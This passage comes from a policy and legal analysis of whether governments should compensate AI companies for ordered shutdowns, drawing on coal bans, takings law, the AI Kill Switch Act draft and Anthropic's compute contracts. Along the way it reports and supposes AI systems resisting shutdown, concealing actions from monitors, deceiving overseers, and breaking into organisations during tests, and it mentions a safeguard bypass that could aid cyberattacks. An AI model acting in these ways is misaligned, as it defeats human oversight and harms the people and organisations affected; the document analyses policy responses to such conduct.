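The companies argued that the Dutch government had invited them to build coal plants and should pay for their lost profits (BNN Bloomberg, 2022). RWE alone wanted €1.4 billion. The government replied that the plants were already losing money and that the owners wanted compensation for bad investments. The companies had no promise to enforce, so they relied on the right to property. They brought their claims under the European Convention on Human Rights and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights (Levashova, 2023).

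The district court in The Hague rejected the claims on 30 November 2022. According to IISD's *Dutch court denies compensation to RWE and Uniper*, the court accepted that the ban interfered with the companies' property, but found the interference lawful because the measures were proportionate and took enough account of the owners' interests. The court also found that the owners could have foreseen a ban if they did not cut the plants' emissions very sharply before 2020.

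GAVC Law's *Dutch court denies RWE Uniper damages for coal phase out* (2022) notes that the judgments came from the court's commercial chamber, not environmental specialists. The court also rejected a defence based on the plants' permits under the European emissions trading system, so it evidently did not treat a permit to emit carbon dioxide as a promise that a plant could burn coal for the rest of its life.

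If companies lose their claims to compensation when they could have foreseen a ban, they have a reason to consider that risk before they build, as Kaplow would want. A clear public warning then works like a cut-off date. But foreseeability is a matter of degree. A company might build a plant believing there is a one-in-five chance of a ban, and a judge looking back after the ban may think the company should have been almost certain of it.

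The court's answer also depended on how the Dutch government had acted. The ban depended partly on the owners' emissions, so they had some influence over whether the government imposed it. The law also gave them years to adapt, which is a form of transition relief. An owner who received an emergency order with no warning would have a stronger argument that the loss was neither foreseeable nor proportionate. Both companies appealed the judgments.

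### Claims under an energy treaty

RWE and Uniper had also filed claims under the Energy Charter Treaty in early 2021. The treaty requires a member country to pay market value for any foreign energy investment it expropriates, and lets the investor bring the claim before international arbitrators instead of the country's own courts. The two companies claimed €2.4 billion in total, according to *RWE's arbitration case against Dutch state over coal ban inadmissible* (2023) by SOMO, a Dutch group that campaigns on corporate conduct.

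Neither claim produced a ruling on whether the coal ban required compensation. The German government took over Uniper's failing parent company in late 2022 and asked Uniper to withdraw. The arbitrators confirmed in March 2023 that the case had ended. A German court ruled RWE's claim inadmissible under European Union law, which restricts such claims by a company from one member country against another member country. RWE later withdrew the claim. By then, SOMO reports, the two cases had cost Dutch taxpayers €5.4 million.

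A treaty can therefore affect investment even if investors never collect compensation under it. A company that counted on the Energy Charter Treaty when it built its plant would have invested as though it had insurance and learned only after the ban that it could not claim.

### How treaty protection can discourage a host country

In *Compensation for Indirect Expropriation in International Investment Agreements*, Aisbett, Karp and McAusland (2010) model how such treaties affect investors and host countries. A duty to compensate encourages foreign investment by stopping a government from exploiting investors once they have built. But if nobody knows in advance whether a project will prove harmful, the duty can make the host country worse off and less willing to let the investor in.

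An invented example shows how this can happen. A foreign company wants to spend $100 million on a plant that would earn it $140 million and bring the host country $20 million in benefits. There is a 20 percent chance that the plant will prove dangerous, in which case the government will close it before it earns anything or does any harm.

Without compensation, the country gains $16 million on average, and the company makes an average profit of $12 million. If a treaty requires the government to refund the cost of a closed plant, the company's average profit rises to $32 million, but the country loses $4 million on average, so the government will refuse a project from which both sides could have gained.

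The country could solve the problem by charging the company $10 million at the outset, much as an insurer charges a premium. The country's average loss of $4 million would become a gain of $6 million, and the company would still expect to make $22 million. But many treaties contain a "national treatment" clause, which requires a country to treat foreign investors no worse than domestic ones. If domestic companies do not pay such a charge, the clause may rule it out. Aisbett and colleagues find that the problem arises from the combination of a duty to compensate and a national treatment clause.

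They propose a "police powers carve-out", which exempts some public-interest regulation from the duty to pay. In the example, the government would owe nothing for closing a dangerous plant but would still have to compensate the company for closing a safe one. The country would again expect to gain $16 million and the company $12 million, so the project would go ahead. In their model, such an exclusion can increase foreign investment and make some parties better off without making any worse off. The safety exclusion at Hinkley Point C similarly separates the two kinds of closure.

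Overinvestment becomes a problem if the treaty also gives the company a right to enter. If the chance of danger is 50 percent, the company and the host country together would lose an average of $20 million on the plant. But if its costs are refunded, the company expects to make $20 million, so it will want to build, and the country will lose $40 million on average.

### New Zealand's proposed bond

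New Zealand's ministers considered promising compensation to the oil and gas industry, which had already faced one ban. In 2018, Jacinda Ardern's government stopped issuing new permits for offshore oil and gas exploration. Companies could continue to use their existing permits, which was a form of grandfathering.

Some investors without permits also said they had lost money. In *Govt trashes NZ reputation, creates $104M losses*, an opposition National Party press release published by Scoop, the party's energy spokesperson said investors faced losses of $104 million. He cited a trade association whose members had surveyed almost 75,000 square kilometres of the country's waters since 2013. Grandfathering did not help these members because their data was valuable mainly to companies bidding for new permits.

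After the 2023 election, a new coalition government planned to lift the ban, but companies feared that a later government would bring it back. The NZ Herald reported that the resources minister, Shane Jones, was looking into a type of bond to reassure them, and that the other two coalition parties were willing to consider compensation for a future ban. According to interest.co.nz, the bond would probably work like an insurance policy backed by public money, but ministers had not published any details. Investors therefore had no text, amount or list of exclusions to rely on.

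interest.co.nz also noted that oil and gas companies already had to provide financial security to the government. Taxpayers had paid almost half a billion dollars to clean up the Tui field after its owner failed in 2019. A bond against a future ban would make the government provide security to the companies as well.

In June 2024, Jones told RNZ (2024) that he "did promote the notion" of a bond, but he also suggested long-term contracts under which gas users would commit to buying a field's output. By December, the government was considering whether to share the risks of exploration, according to *NZ’s government may ask the public to underwrite the risk* (Cooper, 2024). If it did, taxpayers might have to pay when a company drilled and found nothing.

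Sharing that risk could encourage drilling that a promise to pay for a ban would not. Suppose a well costs $50 million and has a 10 percent chance of finding gas worth $400 million. The company expects $40 million in revenue, less than the well costs, so it won't drill, even with full protection against a future ban. If the government refunds half the cost of unsuccessful wells, the company expects another $22.5 million and will drill, although the well is still likely to waste money.

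Parliament repealed the ban in July 2025, according to PE Media Network's *New Zealand is back open for business* (2025). WWF New Zealand's list of ministerial announcements (2026) shows that the government planned to invite expressions of interest in a Gas Security Fund in December 2025. As far as the public record shows, by September 2026 the government had not adopted the bond or any other compensation for a future ban. But some foreign investors may already have similar protection under trade agreements, according to The Conversation's *How the fast track law could expose future NZ governments*.

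It is hard to say how much investment the lack of a promise has prevented. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre counted 49 exploration permits in the decade before the ban and only four, all onshore, after it. But the drop mostly reflects the ban itself, since companies could no longer apply for offshore permits. Exploration had also been disappointing for years, and the last discovery to become commercial was in 2005. The expert added that explorers would consider future demand for gas as well as the risk of another ban.

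The ministers' announcements also include a prospecting application for an unexplored area in March 2026, so at least one company showed interest without a promise of compensation. But prospecting usually costs much less than drilling and developing a field, so the application does not show that companies would make those larger investments without protection.

### Which investors receive a promise

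Governments don't promise compensation at random, so comparing how many projects go ahead with and without a promise would not show how much promises encourage investment. Companies that worry most about a change in the law are the most likely to ask for a promise, and governments are most likely to agree when they badly want the project. For example, EDF was the only nuclear developer ready to build in Britain in 2012, and Glendale bought a failing bank that regulators were anxious to sell.

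Suppose ten companies would build without a promise of payment and five would build only with one. If the government gives promises only to those five, all 15 build, so comparing companies with and without promises would suggest that promises make no difference, even though a third of the projects depended on them. If it gives promises only to the other ten, those ten build and the five do not, so the promises would seem decisive even though they changed nothing. These contracts and treaties are therefore more useful for deciding how to write a promise, and for judging whether a court would enforce it, than for estimating how much extra investment it would cause.

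## What a shut-down AI company could claim today

If the government switched off its model, an American AI company without an agreement like the one for Hinkley Point C would have to rely on its right to property, as RWE and Uniper did. It is uncertain whether a court would treat an emergency order against an AI model as a taking and make the government pay. The US government gave companies a first example in June 2026.

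### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

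The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, reports that Anthropic also complained of a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details.

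Commerce acted under its power to control exports. It can require a licence for a particular export by writing to the company, with immediate effect and without public consultation. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China (15 C.F.R. § 744.22) and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)). The regulation was an odd choice for an order that also covered citizens of allied countries.

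It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A user sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers who use American software online, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access.

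On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order's legality in a federal court in Washington. A company that says Commerce exceeded its powers wants the court to cancel the order, whereas a company seeking compensation for a taking normally accepts that the government had the power to act.

After several weeks, the government relaxed the restrictions on Mythos and later lifted them on both models. CEPA's account of the decision to lift them does not mention compensation, but Anthropic may still have asked for some.

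### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, argues that in June the government had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". On 23 July, he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system.

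The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a draft dated 13 July and posted by Lieu, covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. A start-up whose first model had earned nothing the year before would therefore not be covered, however dangerous the model, unless the department changed the definition in one of its annual updates.

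The department could give an emergency order once it had determined that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
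- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Incidents during structured testing do not count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that this could exclude the breach that preceded the bill, in which an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach began inside an internal test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The facts behind the June order probably would not qualify either, because the government acted on a demonstrated weakness before any of the four incidents had happened.

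An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The draft asks the department to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, or move the services that depend on it to an earlier version. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights, warn its users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied.

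The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The penalty for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. A company whose model earned more than that might pay the penalty and keep running the model, so the government might have to ask a court to enforce the order.

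The draft has no clause on compensation. A company could still sue under the Constitution, but there would be no agreed way to measure its loss, and the government would have no estimate of what it might owe. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) recommends that AI laws include a procedure for compensation claims, such as arbitration, partly because a court may otherwise strike down the whole law. The paper is about laws that force companies to reveal trade secrets, but a shutdown law could include the same procedure.

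The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) listed a kill switch among several proposals but found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto without Republican votes. President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). But Giella also describes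 AI as one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

### When a restriction becomes a taking

A company has its strongest claim if the government takes its property and keeps it. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, the law professor Ilya Somin considers Senator Sanders's proposal that the government take half the stock of the major AI companies an obvious taking, whether or not Sanders calls it a tax. He compares it to a case in which the Supreme Court held that New York took property when it required a building's owner to give up a small part of the roof for cable television equipment.

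An order to switch off a model gives the government no property, which can weaken the company's claim to compensation. The Supreme Court required the government to pay for taking possession of coal mines threatened by strikes during the Second World War. But it found no taking when the government ordered gold mines to close during the war so that their resources could go to copper mining. The owners lost their business for the duration of the order, but the government had not taken over the mines. An AI company would similarly have a better claim if the government seized its data centre to run government software than if it ordered the company to turn the computers off.

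A mere restriction can still be a taking if it destroys all economically beneficial use of the property. Musser calls this the "total wipeout rule". The Supreme Court developed the rule for land and has protected other property much less. When Congress banned the sale of eagle feathers, the Court refused compensation to traders, although the ban destroyed most of the feathers' commercial value. A model's weights are not land, so a court might not apply the rule to them.

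The weights may still be constitutional property. Musser explains that AI companies can protect weights as trade secrets but not through copyright, because weights have no human author. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Musser is concerned with disclosure, which permanently destroys a secret. A shutdown leaves the secret intact, and Lieu's draft would require the company to preserve the weights. A judge could therefore find a total loss if the government published a model's weights, but not if it only switched the model off.

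If the property keeps some value, the court weighs three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978):

- how much value the owner has lost;
- how far the government has interfered with the owner's reasonable "investment-backed expectations";
- the character of the government's action, including how closely it resembles a seizure.

The relative size of the loss depends on what property the court compares it with. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and $30 billion of that comes from one model. A permanent ban on the model destroys all of the model's value but only 30 percent of the company's. Courts prefer to consider the owner's property as a whole, partly because an owner could otherwise make any loss total by defining the property narrowly.

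Courts also count the years after a restriction ends. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, because the land would recover its value when the ban ended. This reasoning suits an AI model less well, because a better model may replace it before the restriction ends. Suppose a model would earn $1.2 billion at a steady rate over the year before it was replaced. A six-week suspension would cost the company about $140 million, but a year-long suspension would cost it the full $1.2 billion, even if the government had called the order temporary and the weights were unharmed. The June order lasted only several weeks, so Anthropic would have had difficulty claiming a total loss even of the two models.

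### Emergencies and nuisances

The government may owe nothing even for property it destroys in an emergency. American troops destroyed oil companies' property during the Japanese invasion of the Philippines in the Second World War to keep it from the enemy, and the Supreme Court refused the companies compensation. Musser mentions emergencies and the protection of public health among the arguments a government could use to defend an AI law.

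The case for this exception would be strong if an AI system were attacking power stations, and weaker if somebody might use a flaw next month, because the government would then have time to consider other measures. Courts developed the exception mainly for wars, and it would become harder to justify the longer an order lasted. In June, the parties disagreed about whether there was an emergency. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert whom Anthropic asked to assess the research behind the order, concluded that the order harmed American cybersecurity.

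Courts have also held that owners have no right to use their property to endanger the public. In 1887, the Supreme Court upheld a Kansas law against making beer, although it left a brewer named Mugler with a brewery he could not use. The rule applies even when the government once encouraged the dangerous use. In the early 1970s, the Nixon administration persuaded Allied-General Nuclear Services to build a nuclear facility. After private investors had spent more than $200 million, later administrations stopped the project because they feared the spread of nuclear weapons. A federal appeals court denied the company compensation.

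An AI company could easily end up in Allied-General's position, with politicians urging it to build quickly and their successors deciding that what it built is too dangerous to run. Encouragement alone was not enough for Allied-General to recover money, and Glendale Federal, which did recover money, had a contract.

### What the company had reason to expect

The expectations factor is the part of takings law most closely connected to moral hazard. American courts, like the Dutch one, are less sympathetic to owners who should have seen a restriction coming. In a case involving a gambling machine dealer, a federal appeals court reasoned that anyone who owns such property must expect new rules to affect its value. Another court rejected claims by petroleum engineers whose contracts in Libya ended because of US sanctions, since relations between the two countries were already getting worse when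 they signed.

The evidence about AI companies' expectations before June 2026 is mixed. California's legislature had already passed SB 1047, a bill requiring shutdown tools, but the governor vetoed it. Two days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that a government lawyer would quote in court. It argued that the government should be able to block models that posed unacceptable risks.

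Anthropic's lawyers would have good replies. Rozenshtein reports that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Trump administration had rescinded an earlier rule that put model weights on the export control list, and its framework for checking new models was voluntary. CEPA reports that the American and British governments both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Amodei had asked for independent assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions, so a company could support such a power without expecting an order like the one in June.

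A company that trains a model in 2027 will find it harder to claim that a shutdown surprised it, because it will know about the June order and the proposals in Congress. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes two bills, H.R. 10538 and S. 5493, that would halt the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Neither has passed, and most bills never do, so they are a weaker warning than a law would be. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, companies would have clear notice for any model they trained afterwards.

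Investors have had notice too. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public earlier in June, after a funding round valued it at $965 billion, and Fortune (2026) suggested that the order could make investors less enthusiastic. The headline of Roytburg (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, went on to name that problem as the government's ability to shut the company down. American companies that sell shares to the public must describe the main risks in a prospectus. A company that lists a government shutdown among them cannot easily argue in court later that nobody expected one.

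Notice does not always defeat a claim. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Supreme Court held that someone who acquires land after a restriction takes effect can still claim that the restriction is a taking. Otherwise a government could avoid ever paying by announcing in advance that it might restrict everything.

The expectations factor also has the weakness that Graetz saw in the appeal to reliance. If courts award compensation whenever companies reasonably expected it, firms that expect compensation will build as if they were insured and then receive it, while firms that expect none will build less and have no expectation for the courts to protect. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so a judge cannot use the test to decide which outcome is right.

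The Supreme Court has tried to limit this problem by requiring more than an owner's private hopes. It has also said that courts should judge expectations objectively, from customs and legal tradition, so a single company cannot improve its claim by convincing itself that it will be paid. But past court decisions are a large part of legal tradition, so courts can still base their decisions on industry-wide expectations that depend on earlier decisions.

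A court could avoid more of the circularity by asking what the developer knew about the danger. If a developer's own tests show that its model resists being switched off, the developer has learned that a shutdown may be necessary, whatever it believes about compensation. However, this approach would give developers a reason not to run such tests, unless courts also considered what a careful developer would have found.

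A formal promise of compensation would change what companies could reasonably expect. The chemical company Monsanto gave the government secret data about its pesticides, and the Supreme Court protected only the data submitted while a statute promised confidentiality. If Congress promised to pay for shutdowns and later repealed the promise, companies that had invested while it was in force could make a similar argument.

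### Losing a model and losing the hardware

A company that has to switch off a model may still have valuable computers. The June order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic could still run other models on the same chips. It could also rent out or sell any chips it owned, whereas the owner of a closed foundry has no similar second use for the furnaces.

Suppose a company owns chips with a market value of $10 billion and a model that adds another $5 billion to the value of its business. If the government permanently bans the model, the company loses $5 billion, or a third of the total. The chips keep their market value because other companies still want them.

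If the government instead stops every company from training or running advanced models, many owners will try to sell or rent out their chips at once. If the chips' price falls to $4 billion, the company loses $11 billion, or 73 percent of the total, though it can still use the chips for scientific computing and other permitted work. Under the total wipeout rule, even this loss would probably not entitle the company to compensation.

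The kind of order therefore affects how much a company loses. H.R. 10538 would forbid companies to train or modify advanced models during its pause, or to deploy models they had not yet released. Chips built for training would lose their main use, but companies could use some of them to run models already on the market. An order that also switched off those models would leave far more hardware idle.

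The total wipeout rule fits a data centre better than it fits a model, because a data centre stands on land. But the land and buildings are among the assets least likely to become worthless. Even if no one could use the site for AI, its owner could store other companies' data there or sell the site and its connection to the electricity grid.

The hardware may also belong to a different company. Amazon supplies computing power to Anthropic, so an order against Anthropic's models could reduce Amazon's income without restricting anything Amazon owns. Amazon would be in much the same position as Michelman's shopkeeper, who lost his customers to a road scheme.

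## Would a promise of compensation speed the AI build-out or make stopping easier?

American law leaves AI companies, their lenders and their suppliers unsure whether the government would owe them anything if it ordered a shutdown. Congress could remove much of that doubt by promising payment in advance. The closest public debates are about AI companies that run out of money or choose to stop, so the likely effects of such a promise must largely be inferred from legal transition theory and from other industries.

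### Bailouts, buyouts and voluntary closure

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" or "guarantee" might help finance the company's infrastructure. She later wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking one (ProgramBusiness, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Rejects Idea Of Federal Bailout*, 2025). David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the country had at least five major companies building frontier models and that if one failed, others would take its place.

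A backstop of this kind would protect lenders if customers didn't want what OpenAI had built, whereas a shutdown promise would pay only if the government ordered the shutdown. Both would give lenders less reason to ask whether the borrower was building too much. Sacks's argument is convincing when a single company fails, but weaker when an order stops the whole industry, because no competitor could take over and the banks and chip makers would all lose money together. The government would then find it hardest to keep refusing aid.

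*Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, by the research group AI Now Institute, claims that a bailout has already begun. It lists direct federal investment in AI companies, tax subsidies for data centres, help with foreign sales, and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres. Most of these measures help companies grow and would pay nothing after a shutdown, but they might still convince investors that the government wouldn't let the industry collapse. If so, some firms already build as though they had partial insurance, and a formal promise would have less effect on how much they build.

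Quartz reports that the Trump administration has discussed acquiring stakes in leading AI companies, an idea that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pitched to it in 2025. The companies would donate shares to a fund that paid returns to the public. Some critics see this as a disguised bailout. A stake would also change the government's incentives, because officials would have to consider part of the owners' loss even if they owed no compensation. If the fund held a tenth of a company worth $1 trillion, an order that destroyed the company would cost the fund $100 billion. The prospect of such a loss might prevent a careless shutdown, but it might also delay a necessary one.

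Schneier and Sanders (Nathan Sanders, not the senator) propose something closer to a buyout in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They write that market incentives turned both companies away from the public purposes their founders had announced. A government that took over the companies would have to pay just compensation, which normally means market value. If the markets had already rejected them, that price might be low, and investors who expected a low price would have little reason to build more.

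The forum post *A frontier AI company should shut down* proposes that a company close itself to show governments and rivals that it takes the danger seriously, but concedes that this probably wouldn't be enough to get the others to slow down together. Compensation could weaken the signal, because observers would find it harder to tell whether the company had stopped because of the danger or the money.

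### How a promise could speed up building

Much of the money for data centres comes from lenders, who don't share in the profits if AI succeeds but can lose money if the government stops it. A bank might, for example, lend $10 billion for a year when safe loans pay 5 percent. If it sees a 10 percent chance of a shutdown, and would then recover only 40 percent of the loan, it has to charge about 12.2 percent interest to earn 5 percent on average. If the government promises to repay the loan with interest after a shutdown, the bank can charge 5 percent, and the borrower saves about $720 million.

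Some projects would go ahead only at the lower rate. A data centre that would earn 9 percent if it stayed open could pay 5 percent but not 12.2. Its average return, including the chance of a shutdown, is about 2 percent, so society would do better to put the money into something safe.

The saving depends on how likely lenders think a shutdown is. If they put the chance at 1 percent, they would charge about 5.7 percent interest without a promise, and the promise would save the borrower only about $66 million.

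A refund of past costs would also reward a company for being large on the day of the shutdown order. Data centres take years to build, so a company that saw an order coming could not build as quickly as the villagers in Pudong, who put up sheds within a week. But it could sign a contract for more chips in a day. If the government promised to cover contracts as well as completed buildings, the company could respond to rumours of an order about as quickly as the villagers did.

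The promise would be most dangerous if made to a company in financial trouble. In an interview reported by Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025), Dario Amodei said that the industry had to commit huge sums to data centres without knowing how quickly AI's economic value would grow. He suggested that some companies were taking too much risk.

Two hypothetical companies have each spent $60 billion and owe lenders $50 billion. One has a successful model and the other does not. The government promises to refund their past costs and takes over their equipment when it pays. The table gives amounts in billions of dollars and ignores the failing company's chance of recovery.

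| | Successful company | Failing company |
|---|---|---|
| Value if it keeps running | 150 | 30 |
| Owners' share after repaying debt | 100 | 0 |
| Refund after a shutdown | 60 | 60 |
| Owners' share of the refund | 10 | 10 |
| Owners' gain or loss from a shutdown | −90 | +10 |

The successful company's owners would still fight the order, but the failing company's owners would welcome it, as would its lenders, who would recover $50 billion instead of $30 billion. The failing company might describe an ordinary fault as a loss of control, or spend less on preventing a real loss of control. The chemical plants that made extra waste gas had a similar incentive, though an AI company could collect its refund only once.

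### Contracts that continue after a shutdown

A promise could still make stopping easier, because AI companies have committed to payments that a shutdown might not end. In late September 2026, Reuters described a confidential prospectus in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. According to the Reuters report, published by CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, about 80 percent of this spending was either non-cancellable or due whether or not Anthropic used the computers.

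| Partner | Amount, in billions of dollars | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 161.2 | Equipment leases that neither side can cancel except after a default |
| Google | At least 111.1 | Anthropic pays any shortfall in its use |
| Amazon | 110 | Similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | Anthropic can cancel only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| xAI | Up to 84.5 | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |
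| AMD | More than 20 | Not stated |

The first four amounts add up to about $414 billion, or 80 percent of the total. Under these terms, an order to switch off Claude would stop much of Anthropic's income but not most of its bills, unless the full contracts treat government orders separately.

Later reports gave larger totals. MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that this estimate mixed firm commitments with spending that might never happen, and that the public prospectus of 26 October redacted the overall figure. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which summarises a Fortune report, says an updated prospectus put the commitments at $895.4 billion through 2045. These totals cover different periods and kinds of contract, so they don't show that Anthropic's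 fixed obligations grew by $377 billion in a few weeks.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company's five largest computing deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing quickly to pay for what it has ordered. This gives it a strong reason to resist even a temporary halt, since at that rate it would owe about $8.6 billion for each month.

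Anthropic's payments to Google or Amazon transfer money between companies, so they are not in themselves a loss to society. Society loses the useful work the chips would have done, minus the value of whatever they can safely do instead. But Anthropic's managers have to find the money, and they will judge a shutdown order by its effect on the company.

If Anthropic could not pay, its suppliers would bear some of the loss. Under a $63 billion deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. UA.News reports that if Anthropic defaults, Broadcom must cover any gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5 percent of the amount outstanding. If an industry-wide shutdown came when $60 billion was outstanding, and the chips sold for only $20 billion, Broadcom would pay the lenders $23.5 billion. The lenders would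 then have recovered $43.5 billion and lost $16.5 billion.

Broadcom would therefore have its own reason to lobby against a shutdown, as would owners of chips with few alternative uses. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom makes, would be harder to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. Compensation that let Anthropic keep paying its leases would also protect Broadcom and the lenders. They might then stop opposing a shutdown, but they would also lose their reason to limit what they lend.

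### Compensation and the reporting of incidents

A company that reports a dangerous incident may be ordered to shut down as a result. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents from 2026 in which AI systems broke into other organisations during tests. Anthropic announced its own cases after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Nobody has shown that Google kept quiet for fear of a shutdown. It may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, in which case compensation would have made little difference.

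If companies hide incidents because they fear a shutdown, the government should make compensation conditional on reporting them. Suppose a company discovers that its $20 billion model has tried to deceive its overseers. If the company hides this, there is an even chance that somebody else will find out and the government will shut the model down. Hiding the incident is therefore worth $10 billion on average, so a payment of more than $10 billion, available only if the company reports the incident itself, would get it to come forward.

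If the government paid the same amount however it learned of an incident, a company could hide the incident and still collect if caught. The company would then have a reason to report only if the payment exceeded $20 billion, the model's full value. A payment that large would also make causing an incident profitable. Paying only for prompt reports would cost less and avoid this problem, but the government would have to be able to tell when the company first knew of the incident.

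### Profits, rivalry and pauses without payment

The promise might have little effect on investment if companies think a shutdown is unlikely. In the earlier worked example, full compensation raised investment by 56 percent when the chance of closure was 20 percent. With a 2 percent chance, it would raise investment by about 4 percent, from 96 to 100. Executives who expect AI to transform the economy may hardly notice a change of this size.

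AI companies may also be unable to buy many more chips, at least for a while. Anthropic told investors that the availability of computing power would be the main limit on future demand for advanced AI. If chip factories already sell everything they can make, a promise that encouraged every company to order more would at first mostly raise chip prices. Over several years, the higher prices would pay for more factories, so a permanent promise could have a larger effect later than in its first year.

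Companies also build because they are competing with each other, and compensation wouldn't change that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and called for slower progress. He also thinks leading American companies are often only a few months apart, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A company that stops alone may lose its customers and best researchers to a competitor, and a refund of what it spent on chips would not bring them back.

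Fortune (2026) described an earlier letter that asked Washington to support tools for pacing AI development worldwide. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause at that point. He said the companies wanted to be able to slow down later with a third party's support. An order that binds every competitor would provide some of that support without any payment.

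Two companies have already slowed down without compensation. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that in September the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI complained that it didn't know whether other laboratories were following comparable standards, and asked for shared standards so that more cautious companies would not fall behind.

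On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. The Associated Press reported that the delay would last at least six weeks and did not follow a specific security incident (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Scripps News reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

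The cost of the delay is hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company will decide for itself when its safety work is finished. The October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors. Anthropic had also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so it was not giving up the income from its latest products.

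Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but this does not prove that investors thought the delay would help the company. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding Anthropic to some of its stock market indexes. Investors who had read the prospectus already knew about part of the delay. One can conclude at most that a six-week delay did not alarm investors enough to outweigh everything else affecting the price.

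These pauses are weak evidence about an emergency shutdown. Both companies chose when to stop, could decide when to restart, and kept selling existing models. A shutdown order could cut off most of a company's income for an unknown period while its lease payments continued.

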